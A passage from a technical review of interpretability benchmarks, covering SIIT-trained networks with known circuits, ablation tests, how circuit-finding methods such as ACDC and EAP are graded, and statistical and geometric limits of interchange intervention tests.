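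| 20 | Detect spam keywords | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| 21 | Extract unique tokens | 4 | 4 | 10.7 | 88.9 | 54.4 |
| 36 | Classify tokens by emoji | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Mean ablation of single components agrees with the swaps, but zero ablation does not. In case 4, zero-ablating the median unaligned component changed the output 75% of the time, so most of the components that should be irrelevant seem to matter a great deal. In the other 15 networks the median was zero, although at least seven of them had at least one unaligned component that affected the output.

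Removing all unaligned components together lowered accuracy in nearly every network. Accuracy fell furthest in Cases 3 and 4, the only regression tasks, where the output is a number and counts as wrong if it changes by 0.05 or more. Among the 14 classification tasks, median accuracy was about 90% with mean ablation (lowest 63%) and 89% with zero ablation (lowest 53%).

### Is zero ablation a fair test?

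Gupta and colleagues concede that the zero-ablation results may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but they say many researchers regard zero ablation as unreliable.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output and can put the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average, or with its value on another input, removes only the information that varies between inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the same explanation for why zeroing an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers. In its experiments, maintaining performance required keeping more components when the others were set to zero than when they were set to their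 averages.

A third version of the 3*x* + 2 network shows how this could happen after SIIT. The aligned node holds 3*x*, and an unaligned node always holds 2. Swapping in the unaligned node's value from another input replaces 2 with 2, so strict accuracy is perfect, but setting that node to zero changes every answer. A regression network with such a constant would look much like case 4.

The spam detector also supports the reply. Swapping its circuit component changed the output every time, but setting it to zero never did. Zero ablation can therefore miss a component that matters, as well as flag one that may not matter.

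So the reply mostly succeeds against the tests on single components if we read the claim about the circuit narrowly, to mean that the aligned components determine how the output varies with the input. Those components may still need constants from the rest of the network, and might not be able to do the task alone.

The measured outputs of the unaligned components only partly fit this explanation. Most of the components with large zero-ablation effects had small outputs that varied little. One exception was the last MLP in case 11, where the task is to count words by length. Gupta and colleagues do not explain this MLP's role.

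The reply is much weaker against the results of removing many components at once. If the unaligned components contributed only constants, replacing each with its average (mean ablation) would change nothing, assuming a separate average for each position in the text. Yet in case 3, mean ablation of all of them left no outputs within the tolerance. Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops to the network being pushed into unfamiliar states, and expect ordinary networks to have the same problem. But replacing components with their averages can only push the network into unfamiliar states if what those components contribute varies.

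They also show that accuracy in case 3 recovers if one accepts larger errors, from 28.9% with a tolerance of 0.1 to 84.1% with 0.25 and 98.9% with 0.5. This is not very reassuring, because the correct answer is a fraction between 0 and 1, so a network that always answered 0.5 would be within 0.5 every time.

A likelier cause is that training swapped only one unaligned component at a time. Four components that each move the output by 0.03 would pass individually under a tolerance of 0.05, but together they could move it by 0.12. Case 8 is a classification task, so its tolerance doesn't explain its errors. There too, zeroing any single component didn't matter, but removing all of them made more than a third of the outputs wrong.

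Gupta and colleagues replaced components only with averages or zeros. Optimal ablation could distinguish missing constants from missing computation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines this method as replacing a component with the constant that does the least damage. If a network still failed with the best constants in place of all its unaligned components, the circuit in the answer key would be incomplete.

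Miller and colleagues found that the score of a circuit in an ordinary language model depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to do. A network trained with swaps has a circuit that is known by the definition swaps test, so grading a tool based on zero ablation against that circuit mixes two definitions.

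### Training runs that fall short

Results also depend on the random starting weights and on the strictness weight. Gupta and colleagues trained models on seven tasks, using ten random starts per task and 20 passes through the data. The standard deviation, averaged over tasks, was 9.4 points for IIA, 8.1 for strict accuracy and 7.0 for behavioural accuracy. Results hardly varied on some tasks but varied a lot on others. A strictness weight that was too low reduced strict accuracy, and one that was too high reduced IIA. For the 16 evaluated models, the researchers chose strictness weights from 0.4 to 10 and fixed the other two loss weights at 1.

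These were short runs, and not all of them reached 100%. The released models trained for as long as they needed, so the variation reflects the difficulty of making a new model more than the quality of the released ones. The 69 later models all had IIA of at least 99.9% and strict accuracy of at least 99.6%, though some fell just short of the target.

The procedure has failed more often than it has worked for researchers outside the original team. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, applied it to 30 more programs from TracrBench and got eight usable models. One program did not compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

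### How closely the models resemble ordinary networks

Gupta and colleagues trained these networks because they wanted networks more realistic than compiled ones. The team compared them with "natural" networks, which learned the same tasks from correct answers alone.

The researchers first compared the weights. For the letter-counting task, they measured how far the distribution of the first MLP's output weights was from the natural network's, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

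The second comparison tests whether a circuit finder gives similar results on the networks. ACDC, a program that tests a network's connections by removing them one at a time, rejects more or fewer components depending on a threshold. At each threshold, the researchers replaced the rejected components' outputs with their averages and measured the remaining accuracy. They then calculated the correlation between these accuracies and the natural network's, averaged over five tasks.

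| Network | Distance from natural weights | Correlation with natural network |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Both kinds of training produce far more realistic networks than the compiler does. Plain IIT scores slightly better than SIIT on both measures, probably because it leaves the unaligned components free to behave as they would in an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues offer this explanation for the correlations but consider the differences too small to support a firm claim. If the difference is real, the strictness loss makes networks slightly less realistic, because ordinary networks tend to use all their components and a network that contains only a known circuit can't.

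Both tests are fairly narrow. The weights in the first test come from one layer for one task. The networks in the second test were the same size as the compiled originals and lacked the additional heads of the released models. The "natural" networks are tiny transformers, each trained on a single task, and are very different from language models.

Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the gradients in the SIIT networks were unnaturally small, possibly because training continued until both accuracies were perfect. Several circuit finders rely on gradients, so small gradients could put them at a disadvantage they wouldn't have on an ordinary model.

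### Several circuits through one MLP

Each model in the collection does one thing, whereas a language model does many things with the same components. *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes transformers trained so that several known circuits pass through the same MLP. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped this would produce *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are a major obstacle to interpreting real models.

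They wrote four algorithms by hand. One checks whether parentheses balance, another checks whether there are more opening than closing ones, and the other two remove repeated letters in different ways. To combine tasks, they put a number identifying the task at the start of each input and reserved an attention head to read it. The combined causal model runs the algorithms side by side. When a shared MLP takes its state from the source, the corresponding variables of all the algorithms take their values from the source too.

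If the base is a string of letters and the source is a string of parentheses, swapping the task number means the causal model has to check whether letters balance. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replace such letters with random parentheses so that the causal model can always compute an answer.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed the training in ways that apply to single circuits. The original strictness loss swaps one unaligned component at a time, and they suspected that a network could keep this loss low through *backup behaviour*, in which one spare component takes over when another is disturbed. The earlier AND network with spare copies of its inputs has a related flaw. Swapping one copy never changes its answer, so it passes the original strictness test, but swapping both together makes it wrong in a quarter of cases. The new training includes each unaligned component in the swap with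 50% probability, so it would swap both copies together about a quarter of the time and penalize the wrong answers.

Another change replaces the three separate updates with one. Gupta and colleagues had found that adding the three losses together and taking a single step gave worse results, and Anders reproduced this. This was worrying because separate steps pull the network towards three different goals in turn, when it should meet all three at once. The cause was a setting of Adam, the usual algorithm for choosing the size of each step. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients, and the default setting of 0.999 averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. Lowering it to 0.9 shortened this to about ten steps, and training on the combined loss then converged.

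The 69 later *InterpBench* models use the combined loss and the random subsets. The 16 models in the ablation tests came before these changes. Swapping many components together during training should help with the weakness those tests exposed, but *InterpBench* does not repeat the tests on the later models.

It is also unknown whether the shared MLPs contain polysemantic neurons, because Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time to check. They had planned to use the models to test sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a network's internal state into meaningful parts. They foresaw that if an autoencoder did not find the expected parts, the fault could lie with either the autoencoder or SIIT.

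### Tasks that a lookup table can solve

In a footnote, Anders and Garriga-Alonso warn that some of the *InterpBench* tasks do not work as intended and that others are pure memorization. Of the models public at the time, they considered cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the most robust.

Two of the tasks show what memorization means here. Case 33 checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, and case 35 alternates capital and lowercase letters in each word. The network receives each word as a single symbol from a short list, so it can't count letters and can only memorize the right answer for each symbol. One MLP can do this as a lookup table. In eight of the 16 evaluated networks, every circuit component has exactly the same effect under mean ablation, which suggests that each of these circuits has only one component.

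The later models are similar, and many of them apply a fixed function to each number in a list, such as squaring it or checking whether it is prime. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled every circuit component in 84 of the models. They found 163 components, an average of 1.94 per circuit, with ten in the largest. Of these, 120 are MLPs and 43 are attention components, so relatively few of the circuits move much information between positions.

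Many of the 84 models also share a circuit. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 because each had the same circuit as one of eight others, and one more because the released model was defective, leaving at most 35 distinct circuits. They still regard networks whose circuits are known by construction as the clearest source of correct answers for this kind of work, because no established method can prove which circuit an ordinary transformer uses.

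The five tasks that Anders and Garriga-Alonso preferred all require the network to compare or count symbols across positions. Four of them, cases 3, 4, 19 and 21, are also the four with the lowest accuracy when all unaligned components are set to zero. So the networks that are hardest for a circuit finder are mostly the ones whose ground-truth circuit is least certain.

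## Grading interpretability methods on networks with known circuits

Gupta and colleagues built their networks to grade *circuit finders*, programs that report which connections in a network matter for a task. A connection, or edge, runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Because of the residual stream, even a tiny transformer has many possible connections. The smallest networks in a later test by Tan and colleagues have 110 connections, and the median circuit there uses 5.7% of its network's connections.

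### From a ranking to a score

Take a hypothetical network that does the earlier letter-counting task with one MLP followed by one attention head. The known circuit runs from input to MLP to head to output. Three other connections are possible. Suppose a circuit finder scores the six like this:

| Connection | Finder's score | In the known circuit? | Circuit found so far | Other connections included so far |
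|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head to output | 0.9 | yes | 1/3 | 0 |
| MLP to head | 0.7 | yes | 2/3 | 0 |
| Input to output | 0.4 | no | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Input to MLP | 0.3 | yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| MLP to output | 0.2 | no | 1 | 2/3 |
| Input to head | 0.1 | no | 1 | 1 |

Each row shows the result of accepting that connection and all those above it. Plotting the fourth column against the fifth gives the *ROC curve*, and the grade is the area under it, or AUROC:

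$$
\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot 1 = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89
$$

This is also the chance that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen connection outside it. Of the nine such pairs here, one is in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

AUROC doesn't require a cutoff, but it can be misleadingly high when the circuit is small. Suppose 15 of a network's 262 connections belong to the circuit, and a method ranks 15 wrong connections first and the 15 right ones next. Its AUROC is 0.94, although none of its top 15 connections are in the circuit.

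Gupta and colleagues also had to convert some methods' output before grading it. One method selects components, not connections, so they counted every connection between two selected components as selected. In the toy network, a perfect selection of components would include both the MLP and the head, so it would be converted to all six connections, three of which are wrong.

### Five circuit finders

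ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the value each connection carries with the value it carries on another input. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection.

Subnetwork probing on nodes gives each component an adjustable mask, and gradient descent sets the masks so that the network still does its task. A penalty for keeping components encourages the removal of unnecessary ones. The edge version learns a mask for each connection instead, so it can keep a component while rejecting some of its connections.

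Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of all connections at once, without replacing any of them. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, it multiplies the difference in $u$'s output between two inputs by the slope of the result with respect to $v$'s input:

$$
\text{estimated effect} = (a_u - a_u')\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}
$$

Here $a_u$ and $a_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two inputs, $a_v$ is the input to $v$, and $m$ measures the network's answer. The version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. This takes more computation but gives a better estimate when the slope changes between them.

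### The 2024 comparison

Gupta and colleagues ran all five methods on their 16 main program-based networks and compared the AUROC scores. The table shows how ACDC compared with each of the others. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
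| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat node probing, though the conversion from components to connections may explain part of the gap. Plain EAP did worst. The test could not distinguish ACDC from EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean the two are equally good, but 16 networks are too few to establish that.

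They also call ACDC substantially better than edge probing. An effect size of 0.541 doesn't support "substantially", because even a small effect starts at 0.56 on the scale they use. With ten pairs of methods to compare, a p-value of 0.028 is not very striking either.

The paper attributes its p-values to the Mann–Whitney U test, which treats two sets of scores as unrelated. But with 16 scores per method, an effect size of 0.742 would give a p-value of about 0.02 in that test. The published figures instead fit a paired test, which compares the methods network by network. A paired test is the better choice here because some circuits are harder than others for every method.

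Earlier comparisons, which had found node probing about as good as ACDC, covered few tasks and mostly treated circuits found by hand as correct. Errors in those circuits can hide a real difference between methods. The larger number of tasks may also have helped to reveal one. Circuits were also harder to find in the trained networks than in compiled ones. ACDC's edge score was at least as high on the compiled version in all but five cases.

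### Very small gradients

The main threat to this comparison is that the SIIT networks have unusually small gradients. The benchmark may therefore underrate EAP and subnetwork probing, which use gradients, unlike ACDC.

This could happen when a network is very confident. Suppose replacing one connection's value moves the network's raw score from 6 to −6, so the probability of the right answer falls from 0.998 to 0.002. At the original input, the probability barely changes with the score (the slope is 0.0025), so EAP predicts a fall of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03. EAP-IG averages the slope over several points, and with eleven evenly spaced points it predicts a fall of 0.91. This fits the results, in which EAP-IG did well and EAP did badly.

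But small gradients alone can't make a ranking worse. If every gradient were a hundred times smaller, all of EAP's estimates would shrink by the same factor and its AUROC would stay the same. To lower the AUROC, the gradients would have to be more misleading for some connections than for others. Subnetwork probing is more vulnerable to small gradients because the penalty for keeping components can outweigh them, although Gupta and colleagues tried a range of penalties.

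Later tests make EAP's failure look less general. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used the same 16 networks plus the name-prediction model and counted the connections each method got wrong. EAP averaged 3.61 errors and EAP-IG 2.98. Tan and colleagues reran all five methods on a different set of 16 networks, 15 of them from the same collection. EAP's median AUROC was only slightly below 0.946, and EAP-IG had the highest median. So EAP's poor result in 2024 may be due as much to the choice of networks or the details of the set-up as to the gradients.

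Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would involve retraining the same circuits while discouraging extreme confidence and checking whether the ranking of the methods changes.

### One small network, one task

Gupta and colleagues accept that results on these networks may not carry over to larger models, because the networks are small and each performs only one task. They still regard the benchmark as a worst-case test, since they expect that a method that can't find the circuit in these networks won't give faithful results on a leading language model.

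That argument works only if everything that makes these networks difficult also makes language models difficult. Small gradients are one difficulty that language models might not share. *MIB*, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, reports that one method ranked connections worse than chance on a trained-in circuit but was the best of all the methods tested on GPT-2.

### Rankings on trained and ordinary networks

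*MIB* compares circuit finders on four ordinary language models and one network trained with SIIT to predict names. The SIIT network's circuit is known, so Mueller and colleagues score the circuit finders on it by AUROC. The ordinary models' circuits are unknown, so for those they measure how well a proposed circuit preserves the model's behaviour. They replace everything outside the circuit with its value on another input and calculate how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. They repeat this at ten circuit sizes, and the final score is roughly the average distance from 1, so lower is better.

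The table gives some of the results for name prediction. Exact patching replaces each connection in turn and measures the effect. One version of EAP-IG averages the slope over points between the two inputs, and the other over points between the internal states those inputs produce. Information flow routes compares a component's output with the next component's input, without intervening. Uniform gradient sampling learns masks. ACDC was not among the methods.

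| Method | SIIT network, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, internal states | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
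| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

EAP-IG on internal states does well everywhere, but the ranking of the other methods varies a good deal between networks. Across all ten methods and variants in the full results, the rank correlation between the SIIT network and Qwen is about 0.65, while between the SIIT network and GPT-2 it is about zero. The correlation between the two ordinary models is only about 0.47, so some of the mismatch would probably remain if every network were ordinary.

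The strangest result is exact patching's AUROC of 0.28, which would rise to 0.72 if its ranking were reversed. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave the method too few examples because it runs slowly, and they note that it tests each connection alone. Either could make a ranking poor, but neither obviously explains why this one is worse than random.

Part of the mismatch may come from the two scores rather than the networks. Tan and colleagues compared both kinds of score on the same SIIT networks. They trained a graph neural network, which takes a network's connections as its input, on the known circuits of 25 networks and tested it on 16 others. It identified the known connections more accurately than node probing did, with a median AUROC of 0.946, but node probing's circuits preserved behaviour better. A set of connections can preserve a network's output without matching the known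 circuit.

The graph network had a high AUROC, but when Tan and colleagues allowed it no more connections than the true circuit contains, its median precision was 0.534, so only about half of its choices were right. ACDC and EAP had higher precision despite slightly lower AUROCs. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC when they drew the ROC curve from ten fixed circuit sizes, but ACDC had the highest when they used every available threshold.

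*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that on name prediction, different methods and metrics find different incomplete sets of attention heads, and none recovers the whole circuit that researchers found by hand. Ordinary models have no known correct circuit that could settle such disagreements. *MIB* was also the basis for a 2025 competition, which scored circuits by how well they preserved the model's behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

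### Circuits that correlation can find

Information flow routes ties with one version of EAP-IG on the SIIT network, but does worse than a random ranking on Gemma and Llama. The strictness loss may explain the difference, since the components whose contributions still vary with the input are mostly the ones in the circuit. A method can then find the circuit just from which values change together. In an ordinary model, many components vary with the input without affecting the answer to the task.

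CircuitLasso, the method Yin and colleagues propose, also works by observation alone. It uses regression to predict each component's activity from that of earlier components and keeps the strongest links. It averaged 3.16 wrong connections, close to EAP-IG's 2.98, and took a third of the time. But if the strictness loss does make circuits detectable by correlation, the test can't show that CircuitLasso would do as well on a language model. The error count also needs a baseline. For a circuit with three connections, a method that reported no connections would make only three errors, and most of the errors by all three methods in this test were missed connections.

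A benchmark by Khan and colleagues shows a similar gap between the two kinds of network. They gave AI agents the circuits of 84 SIIT networks and asked them to explain what each component does and what task the network performs. The agents form a hypothesis about a component, test it with interventions, and try again if the test fails. For comparison, Khan and colleagues also tried three of the agents on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers.

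| Agent's model | Right type of role, SIIT networks | Quality of descriptions, SIIT networks | Right task, SIIT networks | Correct descriptions, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |

There are five types of role, and always guessing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the SIIT networks but got seven of the ten Llama components wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. The Llama circuit contains several components that look important but have little effect under intervention, a source of error that SIIT is designed to remove. One circuit is not enough to rank the agents.

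### When the method and the answer key disagree

When a sparse autoencoder does badly in a test on a SIIT-trained network, either the autoencoder or SIIT could be at fault, which Anders and Garriga-Alonso call a chicken-and-egg problem. The same doubt applies to circuit finders, particularly on the networks that did badly when Gupta and colleagues removed all the unaligned components together. A circuit finder that reports an extra connection in one of those networks loses points, even though the connection may be real and missing from the known circuit.

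Deciding whether the finder or the key is wrong requires a check that relies on neither the finder nor the swaps used in training. The networks are small enough to check thoroughly. One with two layers, each with four heads and an MLP, has ten components, so there are only 1,024 sets of components to hold constant. If holding a disputed component constant never changes the answers, whichever other unaligned components are also held constant, it is a false positive. If the answers do change, the key is incomplete. The constants have to be well chosen, as in optimal ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library with thirteen circuit finders and six ways of evaluating their results, should make it easier to run several checks on the same circuit.

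When a sparse autoencoder fails to find a variable, it is useful to check whether another method can find it in the same place. Mueller and colleagues made this comparison on ordinary models, using distributed alignment search to learn where a variable is. In Llama, they looked for the position of the correct option in multiple-choice science questions. Averaged over layers, IIA was 74% for the learned alignment, 69% for plain neurons and 55% for autoencoder features. Since the other two methods found the variable more successfully, the shortfall lies with the autoencoder features.

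In their addition task, they looked for the digit that Llama would carry from the ones column to the tens. IIA was only 54% for the learned alignment, 47% for neurons and 38% for autoencoder features. Since every method did poorly, the explanation may instead be that Llama doesn't carry digits as in the causal model.

An SIIT network could make the autoencoder comparison cleaner, because the location of each variable is known. Gupta and colleagues did not attempt this comparison because their networks have too few features for an autoencoder to separate. Anders and Garriga-Alonso built networks with several circuits through one MLP to fix that, but nobody seems to have published an autoencoder test on them.

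## What a successful or failed training run shows

A network trained with swaps is a reliable answer key only if it uses the aligned states the same way on ordinary inputs as it does under swaps. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't test this directly, because most swaps put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces.

### States that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use geometry to show that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose a layer has two units, and its states on genuine inputs fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. One input gives $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with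 sides parallel to the axes contains every state that such swaps can produce.

The possible states of a network form a box if any value of the aligned state can occur with any value of the rest. The four quadrants in the digit task come close to this, because almost any digit can appear beside any other. The states in BERT don't, because the words around an aligned position carry much of the same information as the word at that position.

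An unusual state is harmless if later layers ignore whatever is unusual about it. In the two-step adder, unit 2 no longer equals the sum of the other two units after a swap, but the output doesn't depend on unit 2. The danger is that an unusual combination opens a route to the output that has no effect on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with four units, in which the answer is "yes" when $y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$ is positive:

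| State | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Input B | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| A, with unit 2 from B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| B, with unit 2 from A | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | yes |

On genuine inputs, units 1 and 2 are always equal and cancel, so units 3 and 4 decide the answer. Yet swapping unit 2 alone transfers the source's answer every time, so a researcher who aligned the answer with unit 2 would measure an IIA of 100% on these two inputs. Swapping units 3 and 4 together reveals the mistake because it also transfers the answer, but swapping all three unaligned units at once leaves the answer unchanged and hides the mistake. This is another reason to swap random subsets of the unaligned parts, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso did.

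Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical networks. But they study networks whose weights are already fixed, while IIT trains the weights and rewards any route that gives the right answer after a swap, including one that matters only after a swap. For example, a large network could work out the answer from its unaligned states whenever these agree with the aligned state, as they always do on ordinary inputs, and rely on the aligned state only when they disagree. The task loss and the swap loss could then both be close to zero, and the strictness loss might not help, because the network already follows the aligned state in every disagreement.

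A hidden route may also affect the answer only in certain contexts. In another example from the same paper, a network chooses between three classes. An edited internal state produces the intended class when a signal from elsewhere in the network is 0.7. At 0.8, the edited state produces a different class, which no genuine state would do at that signal level. Tests that keep the signal low would miss this. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and checking for units that are active only under intervention.

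### Keeping swapped states realistic

Grant and colleagues also use a loss that pulls each swapped state towards genuine ones. They collect inputs on which the causal model's variables have the values they should have after the swap, and average the network's states on those inputs. With $\hat h$ for the swapped state and $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ for this average, the *counterfactual latent loss* is

$$
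\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(\hat h,\, h_{\mathrm{CL}}\big)
$$

In the two-step adder, the swap from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 3, 5) should give *a* + *b* = 9 and *c* = 5. For every genuine input with those values, such as (4, 5, 5) or (3, 6, 5), the three units hold 9, 14 and 5. The swapped state holds 9, 9 and 5, so the loss penalizes the 9 in unit 2.

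The researchers tested a version of this loss on artificial data with ten classes, using it to train a mapping for distributed alignment search while the network's weights stayed fixed. They measured realism by the *earth mover's distance*, which is how far the swapped states would have to move for their distribution to match the genuine one. Training on the answers alone gave a distance of 0.032 and an IIA of 99.7%, while the new loss gave 0.007 and 99.88%. IIA therefore barely reflected a more than fourfold difference in realism. In a language model with 7 billion weights, adding a small amount of the original loss also made swapped states more realistic without lowering IIA.

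Realism mattered somewhat more when the researchers tested the mappings on classes outside their training data. Across 30 trained mappings, the distance explained 73% of the variation in IIA, with a slope of −0.34. At that slope, reducing the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 would correspond to a gain of less than one percentage point in IIA, which is small in practice for this setting. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden routes but doesn't rule them out. They didn't test adding the same term to the IIT loss, where it would change the network itself.

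### How much a sample of swaps can establish

Even if every swapped state were realistic, researchers could test only a sample of the possible pairs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies standard statistical bounds to this problem. If a researcher draws $n$ swaps independently and fixes $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the measured IIA differs from the true one by no more than

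$$
\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}
$$

This is Hoeffding's bound, which holds whatever the true IIA is. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{3.69/2000} \approx 0.043$, or 4.3 percentage points. Reducing the margin to one percentage point requires about 18,400 swaps.

The margin must be wider if the researcher watches the score and stops when it looks good, because a score that fluctuates will sometimes look good by luck. Asiaee allows for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping times:

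| Swaps tested | Margin, number fixed in advance | Margin, free to stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±9.6 points | ±19.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.4 points |

Hoeffding's bound is loose when nearly all swaps succeed. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in a layer of a digit classifier and measured how often the smaller network responded to swaps as the original did. Showing that the rate was at least 90% took 1,141 swaps with the Hoeffding method and 64 with a method that adapts to how much the results vary. For a simple count of successes and failures, the exact binomial distribution also works. If 1,000 swaps all succeed, the true IIA is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. In a task with 250 billion pairs, like the sentence task from 2022, this still allows about 750 million failures, which could all involve the same rare phrase.

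The formulas assume independent draws. Twenty sources paired with one base are not twenty independent tests, because a base that the network handles badly can spoil all of them. A score is also biased if it determines when training stops. Gupta and colleagues, for example, trained their networks until the scores on validation data were perfect. The wider margins in the table don't correct for this bias, because they apply to one fixed network and training changes the network at every step. Testing on a fresh set of pairs after training avoids the bias.

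A confidence margin also applies only to the kind of swap in the sample. In Asiaee's digit classifier, each remaining unit took its value from the second image with a fixed probability. The smaller network agreed with the original on 99.0% of swaps when that probability was 10%, but on 68.9% when it was 50%. Similarly, an IIA measured on single-variable swaps guarantees nothing about joint swaps. Asiaee notes that no amount of sampling can show whether the chosen explanation captures the network's causal structure.

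### Fitting the mapping after the fact

Distributed alignment search uses a mapping to convert the network's state into new coordinates, makes the swap there, and converts the result back with the inverse mapping. It trains the mapping to make the swaps succeed, so a more flexible mapping has more ways to do so.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the mapping is unrestricted, because any algorithm for a task can then fit any network that solves the task. The proof relies on assumptions that are fairly mild for language models, mainly that different inputs always produce different internal states and that each possible answer can be produced from at least one internal state. The mapping can then work like a lookup table that identifies the inputs behind each combination of swapped values and converts the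 combination into a state from which the network gives the required answer.

Such mappings can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on name prediction, with a causal model that determines the order of the names and then picks one. A non-linear mapping reached 100% IIA on models with random weights, which had learned neither English nor the task. A linear mapping came close to 100% only after the model had been fully trained. IIA was low when the test sentences used names that the mapping hadn't seen in training, so the mapping hadn't found a general rule.

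If networks store their variables linearly, a natural remedy would be to allow only linear mappings. Small recurrent networks sometimes store variables non-linearly, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pre-trained large language model. However, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also mislead. It imagines a language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is "is" (negative) or "are" (positive).

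Suppose "the man" and "the woman" both have the value −0.5 in the verb direction. A linear mapping can choose a diagonal coordinate halfway between the two directions. The source "the woman" differs from the base "the man" by 2 in gender and 0 in verb number. Swapping only the diagonal coordinate spreads that difference over both directions, adding 1 to each:

$$
(-1,\, -0.5) + (1,\, 1) = (0,\, 0.5)
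$$

The verb value is now positive, so the model writes "the man … are", as if gender controlled the verb's number. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search finds such false features in real language models, in tests on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. High IIA is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

IIT with a fixed set of neurons is less vulnerable to this problem. If the aligned set contains both the gender neuron and the verb neuron, the swap copies each neuron's value into the same neuron. Gender changes from −1 to +1, the verb value stays at −0.5, and the model still writes "is". The test correctly fails, and nobody can adjust the alignment afterwards to make it pass.

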